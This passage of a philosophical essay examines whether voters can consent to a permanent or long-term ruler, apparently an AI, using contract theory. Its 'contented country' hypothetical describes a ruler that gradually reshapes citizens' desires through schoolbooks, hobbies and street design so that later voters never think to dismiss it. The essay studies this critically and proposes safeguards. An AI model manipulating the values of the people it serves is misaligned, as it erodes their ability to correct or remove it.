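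The examples of Ulysses, kidney donors and parents support long commitments better than permanent ones. Ulysses expected his sailors to untie him once the ship had passed the island. A kidney donor can't get her kidney back, but the surgeon gains no further power over her. Parents commit themselves to a child who will grow up. Permanent rule would take away only the power to change who makes the decisions, but people need that power to correct mistakes in everything else. A country could address much of the worry about demagogues by requiring two votes, five years apart, to remove the ruler.

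### Four things to put in the permission

Nobody can list a future ruler's acts, so a charter could instead state a purpose, such as improving people's health, or set out a procedure, such as requiring the ruler to publish each law a year in advance. It could also impose outer limits or specify a range of outcomes that people would accept.

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades, because nearly all contracts leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, applies this research to AI. In one example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase on the way, because nobody told it to avoid vases. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because custom, law and common sense fill the gap and she knows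 what her employer would say.

A purpose such as "improve people's health" leaves very large gaps. It might be a usable instruction if human courts and customs fill them, but if the ruler fills them, the voters have in effect approved whatever the ruler judges best. A procedure is easier to understand and check, but a ruler can follow every step and still make a dreadful law. Limits protect people from dangers they can describe.

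*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, strengthens the case for specifying outcomes. Suppose a publisher wants to commission a game that neither she nor the designer can describe yet. They know that it will be worth either £100,000 or £300,000 to her, how likely each figure is, and what it will cost him to make. They can write a contract about those values and leave the description until the game exists. The contract can require both of them to report then what they have got, with payments arranged so that neither gains by lying. Maskin and Tirole showed that, under certain conditions, the parties do as well as if they had described every possible game at the start.

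If this carried over to government, voters would not have to foresee anything the ruler did. They might only need to know that life had a 95% chance of becoming much better, a 4% chance of staying about the same and a 1% chance of becoming much worse. This is close to what Dougherty would require voters to know about the risks.

But the publisher and the designer still need to know the game's possible values and their odds in advance, and to be able to tell what it is worth when it arrives. Voters may have no reliable odds, and they may never learn whether a subtle policy helped or harmed them. The publisher also wants the same thing at the end of the contract as at the beginning. If writing the game somehow changed her taste in games, she could no longer use the figures in the contract to judge whether she had made a good deal.

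### A contented country

Suppose voters approve a charter that contains all four elements, and the ruler then spends thirty years gradually changing what people want. It changes the stories in schoolbooks, makes quiet hobbies cheap, and designs streets so that placid people meet one another more often than quarrelsome people do. It never lies or breaks a stated limit. The voters loved argument, ambition and running their own affairs. Thirty years later, they and their children prefer gardening and agreement, and almost everyone is content. It is hard to say whether anybody authorized this change in what people want.

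The stated purpose was to make people's lives go well, and the ruler can sincerely report that it has succeeded. The voters did not specify whose idea of a good life it should use, because their own was the only one they had when they voted.

The procedure does no better, even if it includes a vote every four years. Suppose people's desire to run their own affairs starts at a score of 100 and falls by 10% each term, and voters accept a change of that size at every election. After seven terms the score is 100 × 0.9^7, or about 48. If the original voters would have refused any total loss greater than a quarter, the ruler passed that limit in its third term, when the score fell to about 73. Yet every electorate found the change it approved acceptable. A summary of everything the ruler now controlled would not have warned later voters, because they were judging it with altered values.

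Outer limits on what the ruler may do look more promising, since people could forbid it to change what they want. But almost every policy changes people's desires a little. A new railway makes people want to live further from work, and a good school makes children want things their parents have never heard of. A narrower limit might work. The ruler could build the railway to improve travel, but could not count a change in people's desires as a reason for building it. Voters could not easily check the ruler's reasons, though a ruler that meant well might obey the rule anyway.

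Specifying outcomes has the same problem as the table about vampires. If the charter requires that people be satisfied with their lives, the contented country passes. If it requires outcomes that the original voters would approve of, the country fails, but the charter also rules out any improvement in values that those voters would have opposed. Voters in 1850 would have been appalled by much that their descendants are proud of.

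In existing societies, parents, advertisers, priests and novelists also change people's desires without asking them. But they encourage different desires, and none of them can predict the result. The ruler would be a single influence, and it would know roughly what everyone would come to want.

The country's later contentment does not amount to consent. If a surgeon operated on a woman's brain without permission, and the operation made her delighted that he had done it, her delight would be an effect of the surgery, not consent to it. People can agree to have their desires changed, as an alcoholic does who wants to stop wanting drink, and voters could do the same. The ruler would have to tell them beforehand which desires it expected to change and in what direction, so that they could judge the change by the values they already had. The contented country never agreed in this way, because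 its voters were not asked whether they wanted their desires changed.

A bolder voter might agree to let the ruler change her values in any direction, knowing that she can't predict the result. She is not mistaken about anything, so on Keren and Lev's view her ignorance need not invalidate her consent. She would formally keep the right to dismiss the ruler. But she would use it only if she disliked what the ruler was doing, and she has let the ruler decide what she dislikes, so in practice she has come very close to giving it up.

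A country could partly protect itself by keeping a few witnesses who had not changed in the same way. The families in the ayahuasca study could compare the person before and after the trip. Some towns could likewise stay outside the ruler's schools and planning rules. Before the first vote, people could also write down what they would never want to stop caring about, and officials could read the answers aloud before each renewal. Later voters might find the answers quaint, but they would know that they had changed and could ask the ruler how much of the change it had caused.
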